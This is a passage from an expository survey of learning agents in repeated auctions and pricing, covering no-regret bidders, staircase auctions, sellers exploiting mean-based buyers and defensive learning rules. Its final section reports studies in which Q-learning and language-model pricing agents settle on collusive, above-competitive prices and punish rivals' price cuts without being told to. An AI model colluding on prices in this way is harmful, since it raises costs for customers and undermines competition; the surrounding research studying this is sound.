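The favorable result for first-price auctions doesn't extend to auctions of several slots. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two advertisers bidding for two slots on a page, where the top slot gets twice as many clicks as the bottom one. The higher bidder gets the top slot, and both advertisers pay their own bid per click. Each advertiser values a click at 1, so if the top slot gets one click and the bottom slot half a click, the two slots are worth 1.5 in total.

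The agents reproduced something like Overture's bidding cycles. They bid almost the same amount and pushed each other's bids up step by step to about 0.5. At that price, an agent does equally well by bidding zero and taking the bottom slot for free, so the bids collapsed and began to climb again.

| | One user's gain | Other user's gain | Seller's revenue | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium without agents | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% |
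| Agents with honest reports | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 31% |
| Agents with strategic reports | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 11% |

The agents cost the seller very little when users report honestly, and most of the loss comes from strategic reports. In equilibrium, one user reports the highest possible value and the other reports about 0.54. The second user's agent then bids zero most of the time and gets the bottom slot almost for free, while the first user pays about 0.17 on average for the top slot.

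Each user would like to be the one who exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money. They would need some way to settle who exaggerates, so real advertisers might not reach the equilibrium that the 11% figure describes. The figure also depends on a formula that closely matches the simulations but that Kolumbus and Nisan could not derive from the learning rule.

### When values keep changing

An advertiser's value for a click may depend on who is searching, what for and when. In *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) assume that each bidder's value is drawn afresh before every auction, and prove that mean-based agents then learn to bid honestly in second-price auctions with high probability. In first-price auctions with two bidders and uniformly distributed values, the agents learn to bid about half their value, as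 in Vickrey's equilibrium.

When values change between auctions, the loser keeps getting feedback. A bidder with a value of 0.5 will sometimes face a rival with a value of 0.3 and sometimes one with a value of 0.45. Even if the rival always bids honestly, a bid of 0.4 loses in the second case, where a bid of 0.5 would have won at a profit. The advantage of honest bidding over every alternative therefore keeps growing.

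The proof also requires agents to begin with a long period of completely random bidding. This helps too, because a high-value agent that bids at random often bids low, and its rival learns from those auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan's agents had neither of these sources of variety. For two bidders with ten equally likely values, the proof needs nearly eight million random auctions to guarantee honest bids about 99% of the time, though agents in simulations learned much faster. Feng and colleagues also got the classical results with agents based on deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate how much each bid will earn. However, other researchers have found collusion among Q-learning bidders in first-price auctions.

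Aggarwal and colleagues defend the fixed-value assumption by noting that online auctions take place many times a second, while an advertiser's value may stay the same for a day or a week before changing. In their view, changes in value matter most when they alter the ranking of the bidders. If the same advertiser always has the highest value, small fluctuations in the others' values do little to help them learn.

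### Faster and slower learners

With fixed values, the result also depends on how quickly the agents learn relative to each other. The loser gets useful feedback only until the winner learns to outbid it, which takes a number of auctions roughly proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the winner's learning rate. If the loser learns at a similar speed, its weights have changed only moderately by then. If the loser learns much faster, it has concentrated nearly all its weight on the honest bid.

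Aggarwal and colleagues proved that the loser in a second-price auction learns to bid honestly if the ratio of its learning rate to the winner's grows without limit as the series of auctions gets longer. If the ratio stays bounded, the loser's average bid remains below its true value, even if it learns twice as fast as the winner. Kolumbus and Nisan's result is the special case in which both rates are equal.

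A seller can't rely on the loser's agent learning faster. If both users' values come from the same distribution, the winner's agent is just as likely to be the faster learner, and if it is, the loser's agent never catches up. Users also have little reason to help, because a user who will lose every auction anyway gains nothing from an agent that bids more honestly.

The seller also cannot solve the problem by switching to another truthful auction that has no random element. Aggarwal and colleagues showed that the loser underbids in every such auction, provided the winner makes a profit and the loser does not learn much faster than the winner.

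### Using randomness to keep the loser learning

In a second-price auction, an honest bid never earns less than a dishonest one, but very often it earns no more. A bidder who understands Vickrey's proof still has enough reason to bid honestly. A learning agent, however, responds only to differences in what its bids would have earned. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore studied strictly truthful auctions, in which an honest bid earns more than any other, whatever the rivals bid. They proved that all mean-based agents learn to bid honestly in such auctions, regardless of their learning rates.

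Their example, the staircase auction, picks one of two bidders by tossing a coin. If that bidder has bid $b$, on a scale from 0 to 1, they win the item with probability $b$. To make honesty optimal, the seller charges about $b/2$ when they win. A bidder with value $v$ who bids $b$ then has an expected gain of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(vb - \tfrac{b^2}{2}\right)$$

which is largest at $b = v$. Bidding too high or too low by an amount $d$ costs $d^2/4$ on average. With a value of 0.5, for example, an honest bid earns 0.0625 and a bid of 0.3 earns 0.0525. The rival's bid doesn't appear in the formula, so even an agent that would lose every second-price auction goes on learning.

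The staircase auction often gives the item to the wrong bidder, and sometimes to nobody, so a seller would not want to use it all the time. But mixing even a small share of staircase auctions with another truthful auction makes the combination strictly truthful. A seller could run a second-price auction 99% of the time and a staircase auction the other 1%, as long as the agents do not know in advance which it will be. As the series of auctions gets longer, the share of staircase auctions can shrink toward zero.

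This also removes users' reason to lie to their own agents. In the earlier example, the user has a value of 0.4 and their rival has reported 0.5. With a 1% share of staircase auctions, the rival's agent eventually learns to bid 0.5. If the user reports 1, their agent wins almost every auction at a price of 0.5, and the user loses about 0.1 each time. If they report honestly, they earn a tiny positive amount from the occasional staircase auction. Aggarwal and colleagues proved that, with a suitable mixture, the most any user can gain by misreporting to their agent shrinks to zero as the series gets longer.

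When learning agents bid, the seller can also earn more than the auction Myerson proved optimal would bring in. For two bidders with values uniform on [0,1], that auction is a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, and it earns 5/12, or about 0.417, if both bid honestly. With learning agents, the price is still at least 1/2 whenever there is a sale. But when both values are above 1/2, the loser's agent often bids too little to raise the price above the reserve. If its bids were spread evenly between zero and its value, average revenue would be about 0.38. Its higher bids are somewhat more likely than its lower ones, so the actual figure lies between 0.38 and 0.417. No other reserve price can reach 0.417. Over a long enough series of auctions, a mixture of Myerson's auction and a few staircase auctions can bring average revenue as close to 0.417 as the seller likes.

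Adding randomness to an auction helps a seller who faces learning agents, but not one whose bidders work out their best action, as Myerson assumed.

### What the seller pays for honest bids

When the number of auctions is limited, the seller has to give up some revenue to teach the agents. Aggarwal and colleagues measure this loss against what a second-price auction with honest bids would have earned over the same $T$ auctions. They assume that agents use the usual learning rate of about $1/\sqrt{T}$.

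Suppose the seller uses the same mixture throughout, with a share $q$ of staircase auctions. The agents need about $\sqrt{T}/q$ auctions to learn to bid honestly, and until then the seller loses revenue because of their low bids. Over the whole series, the staircase auctions themselves cost roughly $qT$. The total loss is therefore about

$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{q} + qT$$

which is smallest when $q$ is about $T^{-1/4}$. Both terms then equal $T^{3/4}$. Aggarwal and colleagues proved that no single truthful auction, used throughout, can improve on this rate for every pair of values.

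The seller can do better by separating the two phases. It first runs only staircase auctions until the agents have learned to be honest, then switches to second-price auctions for good. The agents stay honest after the switch, because a second-price auction never gives them a reason to prefer another bid. The loss falls to about $\sqrt{T}$, and no truthful schedule can improve on that rate, because agents with this learning rate need about $\sqrt{T}$ auctions to learn anything much. Leaving out constant factors, the two rates compare as follows:

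| Number of auctions | $T^{3/4}$ | Loss per auction | $\sqrt{T}$ | Loss per auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 31,600 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |

In both cases the loss per auction tends to zero, but much faster with a switch. The seller must fix the date of the switch in advance. If the date depended on the bids, bidders might have a reason to distort their bids to bring the switch forward or delay it.

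The constant factors are large, however. With $\Delta$ bid steps between 0 and 1, the guaranteed limit on the loss is about $\Delta^2\sqrt{T}$. With 100 steps, this limit exceeds the value of everything sold unless there are more than 100 million auctions. The limit is so high because a bid one step too low costs the bidder very little, so the agent takes a long time to rule it out. Aggarwal and colleagues proved that no truthful auction for two bidders can make such small errors much more costly. The real loss should be smaller, since the proof of the limit assumes that the seller earns nothing until both agents are exactly honest.

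The guarantees also hold for more than two bidders and for agents that see only what their actual bid earned, but learning takes longer in both cases.

### How far the results reach

The evidence that learning agents can undermine honesty consists of theorems and simulations, mostly with two bidders. The assumption about how advertisers behave has some support. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Nekipelov and others, which found that bidding on Microsoft's Bing was consistent with no-regret learning, but this does not show that advertisers lie to their own programs. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the seller's loss to be smaller in large markets, where many advertisers compete and different ones take part in each auction, though they say it is far from clear that the loss would be small.

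Many advertisers also have a budget or a target return, which the models above leave out. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (2026) describes the usual approach, pacing. Before each auction, the program chooses a multiplier and bids that fraction of the advertiser's value. With a multiplier of 0.6, an advertiser who values a click at 1 bids 0.6, even in a second-price auction. A low bid may therefore reflect a tight budget rather than a failure to learn, and a seller who wants to correct underbidding would first have to determine which is the cause.

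Honesty can also stop being the best policy when the program and its user have different time horizons. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) proposes a system in which users tell a bidding program how much they value the attention their posts receive. The program then chooses the bids that should serve the user best over the current round and the next. Honest reporting is a best choice, though not always the only one, if the platform correctly estimates what posts will be worth to users in the next round and users want to maximise their short-term benefit. A user who is about to leave the platform does better by misreporting, because the program would otherwise save part of the budget for a round the user will miss.

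## Is the proven optimum still optimal against learners?

Suppose a seller faces the same buyer round after round. If the buyer picks the best action in each round, the seller can do no better than post Myerson's price every time. But many bidding programs pick whatever has worked best so far. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed that a seller who knows this can earn more than by posting Myerson's price, and even take almost everything the item is worth to the buyer.

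### Programs that follow past totals

The result concerns mean-based algorithms, which rarely pick an action with a clearly worse past total. Formally, let $\sigma_{a,t}$ be the total that action $a$ would have earned up to round $t$. Over $T$ rounds, an algorithm is $\gamma$-mean-based if, for any two actions $a$ and $b$,

$$\sigma_{a,t} < \sigma_{b,t} - \gamma T \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr[a_t = a] \le \gamma$$

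A learning algorithm is mean-based if, for some $\gamma$ that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, it chooses an action with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever that action's cumulative reward trails another's by more than $\gamma T$. Exponential weights with a learning rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ is an example. Over 10,000 rounds, it meets this condition with $\gamma \approx 0.034$, so an action that trails by 340 has at most about a 3.4% chance of being chosen. Over a million rounds, $\gamma$ falls to about 0.005.

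### Free first, expensive later

In the model, the buyer's value is redrawn each round, and the program keeps a separate set of totals for each value. Braverman and colleagues note that this is equivalent to having many buyers with fixed values, one of whom arrives at random each round, if the seller can't tell them apart. The example is easier to follow that way.

A quarter of arrivals value the item at 1, a quarter at 1/2 and half at 1/4. The average value is 1/2. Fixed prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 each earn 1/4 per round, and no other fixed price earns more, so Myerson's revenue over $T$ rounds is $T/4$.

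Now the seller offers only two bids. A bid of 0 gets nothing and costs nothing. A bid of 1 always gets the item, which is free for the first half of the rounds and costs 1 in the second half. Each buyer builds up a large total for bidding 1 and then slowly uses it up. The totals below count every round as if that buyer had been present:

| Buyer's value | Total for bidding 1 at halfway | Change per round after that | Stops buying | Seller's revenue |
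|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | $T/8$ | −3/4 | after $2T/3$ rounds | $\tfrac12 \cdot T/6 = T/12$ |
| 1/2 | $T/4$ | −1/2 | at the very end | $\tfrac14 \cdot T/2 = T/8$ |
| 1 | $T/2$ | 0 | never | $\tfrac14 \cdot T/2 = T/8$ |

The seller earns $T/3$, a third more than Myerson's price would bring in. The learning algorithms still meet their no-regret guarantee. The buyer with value 1/2 ends with a gain of zero, the same as either fixed bid would have earned.

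The extra revenue doesn't have to come at the buyers' expense. Their average gain is 1/8 per round, the same as under a fixed price of 1/2. The new scheme sells two thirds of the time to buyers with value 1/4, who would be shut out at a price of 1/2.

### Taking nearly the whole value

With more options, the seller can take nearly all of the buyer's value. For any $\epsilon > 0$, Braverman and colleagues construct a scheme that earns at least $(1-\epsilon)$ times the buyer's expected value per round, minus an amount that becomes negligible as $T$ grows. In the example, total revenue approaches $T/2$, double Myerson's revenue. No scheme can earn more from a no-regret buyer, because the buyer could always bid zero and lose nothing.

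The scheme offers many options, each with three stages: first it gives nothing, then it gives the item away, and then it charges 1. The seller staggers the stages so that by the time the charges have cancelled a buyer's gains from one option, the next has become attractive. Buyers with value 1/4 pay 1 in about a quarter of the rounds and get the item free in nearly all the others, so they pay about 1/4 on average. Buyers with value 1/2 pay in about half the rounds. The seller does not need to know the distribution of values, and about 59 options are enough to get within 10% of the full value.

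In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) extended the result to any number of mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. This is harder because the seller must identify the highest-value buyer in each round and still leave that buyer with almost no surplus. Their auction alternates between second-price rounds, which teach buyers to bid differently for different values, and rounds with large surcharges. They call it "fairly impractical" and do not offer it as a guide for real sellers.

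### Buyers who never overbid

Both schemes get buyers to bid more than the item is worth to them. Nobody has a reason to do that in a first-price or second-price auction, so a well-designed bidding program might exclude such bids from the start. Even if buyers never overbid, the seller can still earn more than with Myerson's price, but the gain is smaller.

In the example, let a bid of 1/2 always win and pay 1/2. A bid of 1/4 gets nothing for the first third of the rounds, and after that it wins and pays 1/4. (In practice the seller would charge a sliver less, to break ties.)

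- Buyers with value 1/4 bid 1/4 and get the item in the last two thirds of the rounds. They contribute $T/12$.
- Buyers with value 1/2 bid 1/2 for the first third, then switch to 1/4 as soon as it starts winning. They also contribute $T/12$.
- Buyers with value 1 gain 1/2 per round from the start by bidding 1/2. A bid of 1/4 would gain 3/4 per round, but only after $T/3$, and its total does not catch up until the last round. They never switch, and contribute $T/8$.

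The total is $7T/24$, about 17% more than $T/4$. This mechanism is in effect a first-price auction with a reserve price that falls over time. Braverman and colleagues proved that auctions of this form are the best a seller can do against one mean-based buyer who never overbids, but they are not always the best with several buyers.

A truthful auction could not produce these payments. Buyers with values 1/2 and 1 both get the item in every round, but the first pay 1/3 on average and the second pay 1/2. To see what has gone missing, let $x_j$ be the share of rounds in which a buyer with value $v_j$ gets the item, and $u_j$ that buyer's average gain. For every $v_i > v_j$, truthfulness and the no-regret property require, respectively,

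$$u_i \ge (v_i - v_j)x_j + u_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_i \ge (v_i - v_j)x_j$$

A truthful auction must leave the high-value buyer at least as well off as if they had copied the low-value buyer, whose value is $v_j$. A no-regret learner only has to match someone who bids $v_j$ in every round, and that person may pay the full $v_j$ each time. This minimum is lower by $u_j$, the low-value buyer's own gain, and the seller can exploit the difference. In the example, buyers with value 1 gain 1/2 per round but would have gained 2/3 by copying those with value 1/2.

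Depending on the distribution of values, the falling reserve can earn an arbitrarily large multiple of Myerson's revenue, but the known example needs a very wide range of values. If the chance that a value is at least $p$ is $1/p$, up to a maximum of $H$, every fixed price earns 1, while the falling reserve earns an amount proportional to $\ln \ln H$. Even when $H$ is a million, $\ln \ln H$ is only about 2.6.

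### A learning rule that restores Myerson's optimum

The buyers with value 1/2 could have protected themselves by copying those with value 1/4, who stopped buying after $2T/3$ rounds. They would then have gained $T/6$ instead of zero. Braverman and colleagues turned this into a learning rule. For each value, the program runs a no-regret algorithm that chooses among the ordinary bids and, for every lower value $v'$, the extra action "bid as I would if my value were $v'$". It therefore ends up with no regret towards any fixed bid or towards how it would have played with a lower value.

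Against the free-then-expensive scheme, buyers with value 1/2 now leave at the same time as those with value 1/4. The revenue from them drops from $T/8$ to $T/24$, which returns the seller's total to $T/4$. Under the theorem, no scheme, even one that reacts to the buyer's behaviour, can earn average revenue that exceeds Myerson's by more than an amount that vanishes over time.

The proof works because a buyer who does not regret failing to play as if their value were $v'$ is much like one who does not want to report $v'$. For each value, the proof averages over all rounds how often the buyer gets the item and what they pay. These averages form a menu, and the learning rule ensures that no buyer would much prefer the entry for a lower value. The menu can therefore be turned into an almost truthful one-round mechanism with the same revenue, and Myerson's theorem limits what any such mechanism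 can earn. In the original theorem, the auction's rules make honesty optimal, but here the buyer's learning rule does so even if the seller's rules do not. With several bidders, the result also requires that no bidder regret failing to play as if its value were higher. The seller can then do no better than run Myerson's auction every round.

### Protection from ordinary algorithms

This protection increases regret. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that if values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the rule's regret over $T$ rounds grows like $T^{7/8}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for good ordinary algorithms. Over a million rounds, that is roughly 178,000 against 1,000, ignoring constants. The paper also shows that ordinary algorithms can give the same protection if they receive a different kind of feedback.

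The idea, which builds on work by Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, is to learn one bidding strategy for all values together. Suppose a buyer's value is uniform on [0,1], the reserve price is 0.6, and the program currently bids 0.6 whenever the value is above 0.3. It buys with probability $p = 0.7$, so the seller earns $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$ on average, well above Myerson's 0.25. But at the threshold $\theta = 0.3$, the buyer pays 0.6 for something worth 0.3. If the program bought slightly more often, its gain would change at the rate $g = 0.3 - 0.6 = -0.3$. In general,

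$$\text{revenue} + p\,g = p\,\theta \le \text{Myerson's revenue}$$

because $p\,\theta$ is what a posted price of $\theta$ would earn. Here, $0.42 - 0.21 = 0.21$. The seller can beat Myerson in a round only if $g$ is negative, which is a signal to buy less. A no-regret algorithm that receives $g$ as its feedback cannot ignore such signals for long. The sum of $-p\,g$ over all rounds is its regret, measured by these signals, for not having always bid zero, and it grows only like $\sqrt{T}$.

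Exponential weights can be easy to exploit in one form and safe in another. If the program keeps separate totals for each value, a long run of free items builds up a large credit for buying. If it instead learns a single strategy for all values, it soon buys at almost every value, the threshold drops close to zero, and further free items add almost nothing to the credit. When the price jumps to 1, the program quickly stops buying.

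Low regret in the usual sense doesn't stop a buyer from paying more than Myerson's revenue on average. Cai, Luo and colleagues construct a buyer who pays more than that despite having negative regret, which means doing better than every fixed strategy. Their method of preventing this works even if the buyer has to estimate the distribution of their own values along the way. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* covers several bidders and a seller who changes the auction format every round, provided that a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a zero bid costs nothing. It assumes that bidders know the distribution of their own values and can see what every possible bid would have earned.

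Outside auctions, a learning algorithm needs stronger protection. For any algorithm with swap regret $R$ (the gain it missed by not consistently replacing some actions with others), *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) constructs a game in which an opponent earns $R/2$ more than its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by announcing its strategy in advance and letting the learner respond. Hartline notes that the Stackelberg value in the pricing game is Myerson's revenue. For games with private values, the 2022 paper proposes a more demanding measure, polytope swap regret, and proves that keeping it low is enough to limit the opponent. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) shows that keeping it low is also necessary for a large class of algorithms, since an opponent can otherwise exploit them in some game. That game need not be an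 auction, which is why the less demanding protection is enough for bidders.

### When the seller recognises the buyer

All of these defences assume that the buyer's value changes from round to round, or that the seller cannot tell buyers apart. Okumura (2026), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, studies a buyer whose value stays the same and whom the seller can recognise. In that setting, a seller can exploit every no-regret algorithm, including those with low swap regret.

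Suppose the buyer's value is 0.2 with probability 3/4 and 0.4 with probability 1/4. The best fixed price is 0.2, which earns 0.2 and leaves a high-value buyer with a gain of 0.2. An adaptive seller starts by charging 0.3. A high-value buyer's program learns to buy and a low-value buyer's program learns not to, which reveals the value. The seller then charges the high-value buyer 0.39 or the low-value buyer 0.19 for the rest of the series, and the program learns to accept. Average revenue rises to about 0.24, and the high-value buyer keeps only 0.01 per round. The program can't avoid revealing the value, because a no-regret algorithm must respond well to any price that stays the same for long enough.

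Okumura builds a rule that prevents this. The program first tries every action equally often, in an order that doesn't depend on the buyer's value, and records how often each action wins and what it costs. It then learns which action is best while checking new results against those records. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it stops buying permanently. A seller who knows the rule and wants to maximise revenue must therefore fix its terms before learning anything about the buyer. In the long run, every type of buyer gains at least as much as under the best fixed menu of prices, so the high-value buyer in the example keeps 0.2. If the seller doesn't adapt, the rule learns about as fast as any algorithm can.

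However, the program cannot distinguish exploitation from an innocent change in the market. If the seller's costs rise and prices go up for everyone, the program may leave the market permanently, even though the item is still worth buying. It also protects the buyer's share only if the seller knows about the threat to leave and believes it.

### A smaller loss that learners cannot avoid

When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the opponent of a no-regret learner can earn at most the learner's regret plus the value of the game, which is what the opponent can guarantee itself by playing well. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, asked how much of that regret an opponent who knows the algorithm can collect. They studied a large family of algorithms that choose actions by their past total payoffs but use a penalty, called a regulariser, to avoid switching abruptly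 to the action currently ahead. The family includes exponential weights and a form of gradient ascent.

If some of the learner's actions are bad replies to the opponent's safest strategy, the opponent can play that strategy and gain while the learner learns to avoid them. This gain is proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so slow learners lose more. If there are no such actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, the opponent can usually alternate between two slightly different strategies so that the learner's adjustments always come too late. Over $T$ rounds, that gains the opponent an amount proportional to $\eta T$, so fast learners lose more. The learner does best with $\eta$ near $1/\sqrt{T}$, which makes both amounts grow like $\sqrt{T}$. Leaving out constants, this is about 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

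The regulariser affects how long the losses last. Gradient ascent drops a bad action completely after a limited time, while exponential weights only makes it less and less likely, so a small loss remains. In both cases the loss per round shrinks to zero, whereas the seller in the pricing example gains a fixed amount per round for as long as the series lasts. The limit that protects learners in zero-sum games doesn't apply to sales, because a trade can benefit both sides.

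### Wouldn't buyers notice?

A learning buyer who values an item at 1/2 can go on paying 1 for it through half of a long series. Braverman and colleagues agree that a more thoughtful learner would do better, but they argue that the mistake is obvious only to someone who knows the seller's plan. After thousands of good rounds, a bidder cannot easily tell whether a run of bad ones is temporary or the new normal. Search engines also rarely publish how they set reserve prices, so even a company that is the only bidder on its own name may face a reserve that changes with its past bids.

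This is a fair answer for off-the-shelf algorithms, but many programs in changing markets give more weight to recent results, and those programs are not mean-based. Suppose the buyers in the example counted only the last $T/10$ rounds. After the price jumped to 1, those with value 1/4 would leave within $T/40$ rounds and those with value 1/2 within $T/20$. The seller would earn at most $0.15T$, less than Myerson's $T/4$. A seller who knew how many past rounds the program counted might design a different scheme, but would have to know much more about the buyer than the original scheme requires.

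There is little evidence about real sellers. The Bing study, which prompted this research, doesn't show that the bidders' programs were mean-based. The exploitation results are theorems, and none of these papers documents a seller using such a scheme.

### Optimal against whom?

The pricing example becomes a small game if each side can choose its rule. In this table, the fixed price is 1/2, and each cell gives the seller's revenue followed by the buyers' gain:

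| Buyers' learning rule | Fixed price | Free, then 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-based | $T/4$, $T/8$ | $T/3$, $T/8$ |
| Also no regret towards lower values | $T/4$, $T/8$ | $T/4$, $T/6$ |

Myerson's price is optimal for the seller in the bottom row but not in the top row, although the item, the buyers and their values are the same. The theorem assumes that buyers work out their best action, so whether it applies depends on the software they use.

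Similarly, the buyer's best rule depends on the seller. A program that always bids zero cannot be exploited, but it never buys anything. Okumura's rule does well against a scheming seller and badly in a market that merely drifts. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. Mean-based algorithms are dominated, as Cai, Luo and colleagues report from earlier work. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) reports that algorithms with no swap regret are not dominated, though they may not be the best choice against a particular seller.

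The left-hand column of the table also suggests that the safe outcome may not last. As long as the seller posts a fixed price, buyers earn nothing extra from the more careful learning rule, so they could go back to a simpler one without losing anything. The seller would then have a reason to stop posting Myerson's price.

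## Do learning agents settle on collusive prices?

When several learning programs operate in the same market, those that bid can end up paying sellers far less than the competitive price, and those that set prices can end up charging customers far more, even though nobody told them to cooperate. Economists call this algorithmic collusion, but they disagree about whether the programs really collude or merely learn badly.

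### How Q-learning works

Much of the evidence concerns Q-learning, a simple method that many more advanced AI systems build on. A Q-learning bidder keeps one number, $Q(b)$, for each bid $b$ it can make. The number estimates everything the bidder will earn from now on if it bids $b$ next and chooses well afterwards. After each auction, the program updates the number for the bid it has just made:

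$$Q(b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(b) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b'} Q(b')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the payoff from the auction, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ is the weight on future payoffs. The program usually makes the bid with the highest estimate but occasionally tries one at random.

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) sets $\alpha$ to 0.05 and $\gamma$ to 0.99. Suppose two bidders each value the item at 1 and both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns an average of 0.35 per auction, so the estimate for 0.30 settles near 0.35/(1 − 0.99) = 35. If one bidder's estimate for 0.35 is 34, a win at that bid earns 0.65 and raises the estimate to about 34.07. After 29 such wins, the estimate passes 35 and the bidder switches to 0.35.

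### Why first-price bids stay low

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, with two learning agents choosing among 19 possible bids from 0.05 to 0.95. In a single auction, whether first-price or second-price, the only equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95. The agents reached that equilibrium in the second-price auctions, and the seller earned 0.95 per auction. In the first-price auctions they ended up bidding much less, and the seller earned 0.24 on average.

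The difference comes from what happens after one bidder breaks away from a shared bid. If the rival bids 0.30, the gains from outbidding it are:

| Winning bid | Gain in a first-price auction | Gain in a second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

In the first-price auction, the program learns to overbid by a single step. The following cycle then keeps bids low:

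1. One bidder moves from 0.30 to 0.35 and wins every auction.
2. The other earns nothing, so its estimate for 0.30 slowly falls and it starts trying other bids.
3. It reaches 0.35 as well. Both now win half the auctions and earn 0.325 on average, less than the 0.35 they earned before.
4. The first bidder's estimate for 0.30 still dates from the better period, so it tries that bid again. If the other does the same, they are back where they started.

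In the second-price auction, the winner earns 0.70 with any bid above its rival's, so it has no incentive to lower its bid towards the rival's. When the two bidders next bid the same amount, that amount tends to be higher, and bids climb to 0.95.

Further simulations ruled out several other explanations. Bids were also competitive when the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids, with nearly all the weight on the second, so the second-price result does not depend on the existence of a dominant strategy. Letting the programs try only neighbouring bids made little difference. When both formats started from low bids and the programs explored enough, only the first-price bids stayed low. But when Banchio and Skrzypacz added an artificial push towards lower bids, the second-price bids also fell below the competitive level.

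The seller can break the cycle by telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. A program can then calculate what every possible bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. In step 4, it calculates that 0.30 would have lost to a rival bidding 0.35, so it lowers its outdated estimate for 0.30. In 500 simulations with this change, first-price bids rose close to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information when it moved Ad Manager to first-price auctions.

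Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that the same disclosure might help more sophisticated programs collude. A program that remembered recent bids could use the information to check whether its rival was cooperating, for instance by taking turns to win.

### Why other learners reverse the ranking

Kolumbus and Nisan's no-regret agents produced the opposite ranking, with low prices in second-price auctions and competitive ones in first-price auctions. The two experiments differ in several ways:

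| | Q-learning | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders' values | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 |
| Feedback | Payoff of the bid made | Payoff of every possible bid |
| Competitive price | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Second-price result | 0.95 | About 0.27 |
| First-price result | 0.24 | About 0.5 |

Feedback explains much of the first-price difference, since Q-learners also bid competitively once they can evaluate every bid. The learning rule matters too. Some algorithms, such as the no-regret algorithm Exp3, learn only from their own payoffs and compensate for this limited feedback by giving extra weight to results from bids they rarely try. In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024) paired Q-learners with Exp3 and other common algorithms, and the low bids disappeared.

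The difference in the second-price results probably has more to do with the bidders' values. A bidder with a value of 1 can always earn something by matching a rival's 0.95, so a losing program can still gain by bidding more. Kolumbus and Nisan's low-value agent had nothing to gain from bidding more once its rival had learned to outbid it. A Q-learner with a value of 0.5 would face the same problem, though Banchio and Skrzypacz left unequal values for later research.

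No auction format is therefore safer for every kind of learner. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner reproduced the result for Q-learners, but found that low bids did not occur reliably when they changed the programs' settings, even if both bidders used Q-learning. They conclude that collusion is "an exception and not the rule".

They offer another explanation for reports that revenue fell after advertising exchanges moved to first-price auctions. Advertising agencies often maximise the return on each dollar spent, because their clients give them a fixed budget and don't expect unspent money back. With such bidders and little competition, a first-price auction earns less than a second-price auction even in equilibrium, so a drop in revenue is weak evidence of collusion.

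### Prices above the competitive level

Research on algorithmic collusion began with firms that set prices. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and each attracts more customers if it charges less than the other. In the demand model that Emilio Calvano and colleagues used in an influential 2020 study, and that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, adopted later, the profits are:

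| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.70 | 1.92 | 40.8 | 22.2 |

The firms' combined profit is highest when both charge 1.92, but each can gain at the other's expense by charging less. The threat of a price war can remove this incentive. If B responds to A's price cut with a long enough price war, A loses more later than it gains from the cut.

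Calvano and colleagues gave Q-learning programs a memory of recent prices and found that they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while, though nobody had programmed it to do so, and then gradually returned to the high price.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) later showed that firms can end up with high prices even when their programs have no means of punishing a rival. Each firm repeatedly estimates demand and charges the price that is optimal under that estimate.

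Firms can arrive at collusive prices by misestimating demand. Suppose each firm sells $10 - 2p + p'$ units at no cost, where $p$ is its own price and $p'$ is its rival's. The competitive price is 3.33. But if the two prices have tended to rise and fall together by the same amount, a firm that ignores its rival sees sales drop by only one unit, not two, for each unit increase in price. It concludes that demand is $10 - p$ and charges 5, which is the monopoly price. If both firms do this, each sells 5 units, just as it predicted, so neither sees its mistake.

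Many common learning algorithms settle on competitive prices, given enough time. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested every pairing of seven such algorithms in a market where the cheaper firm gets all the customers. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB had reached the competitive region. UCB favours prices that have done well or that it has seldom tried. When two copies of UCB were paired, the price stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price.

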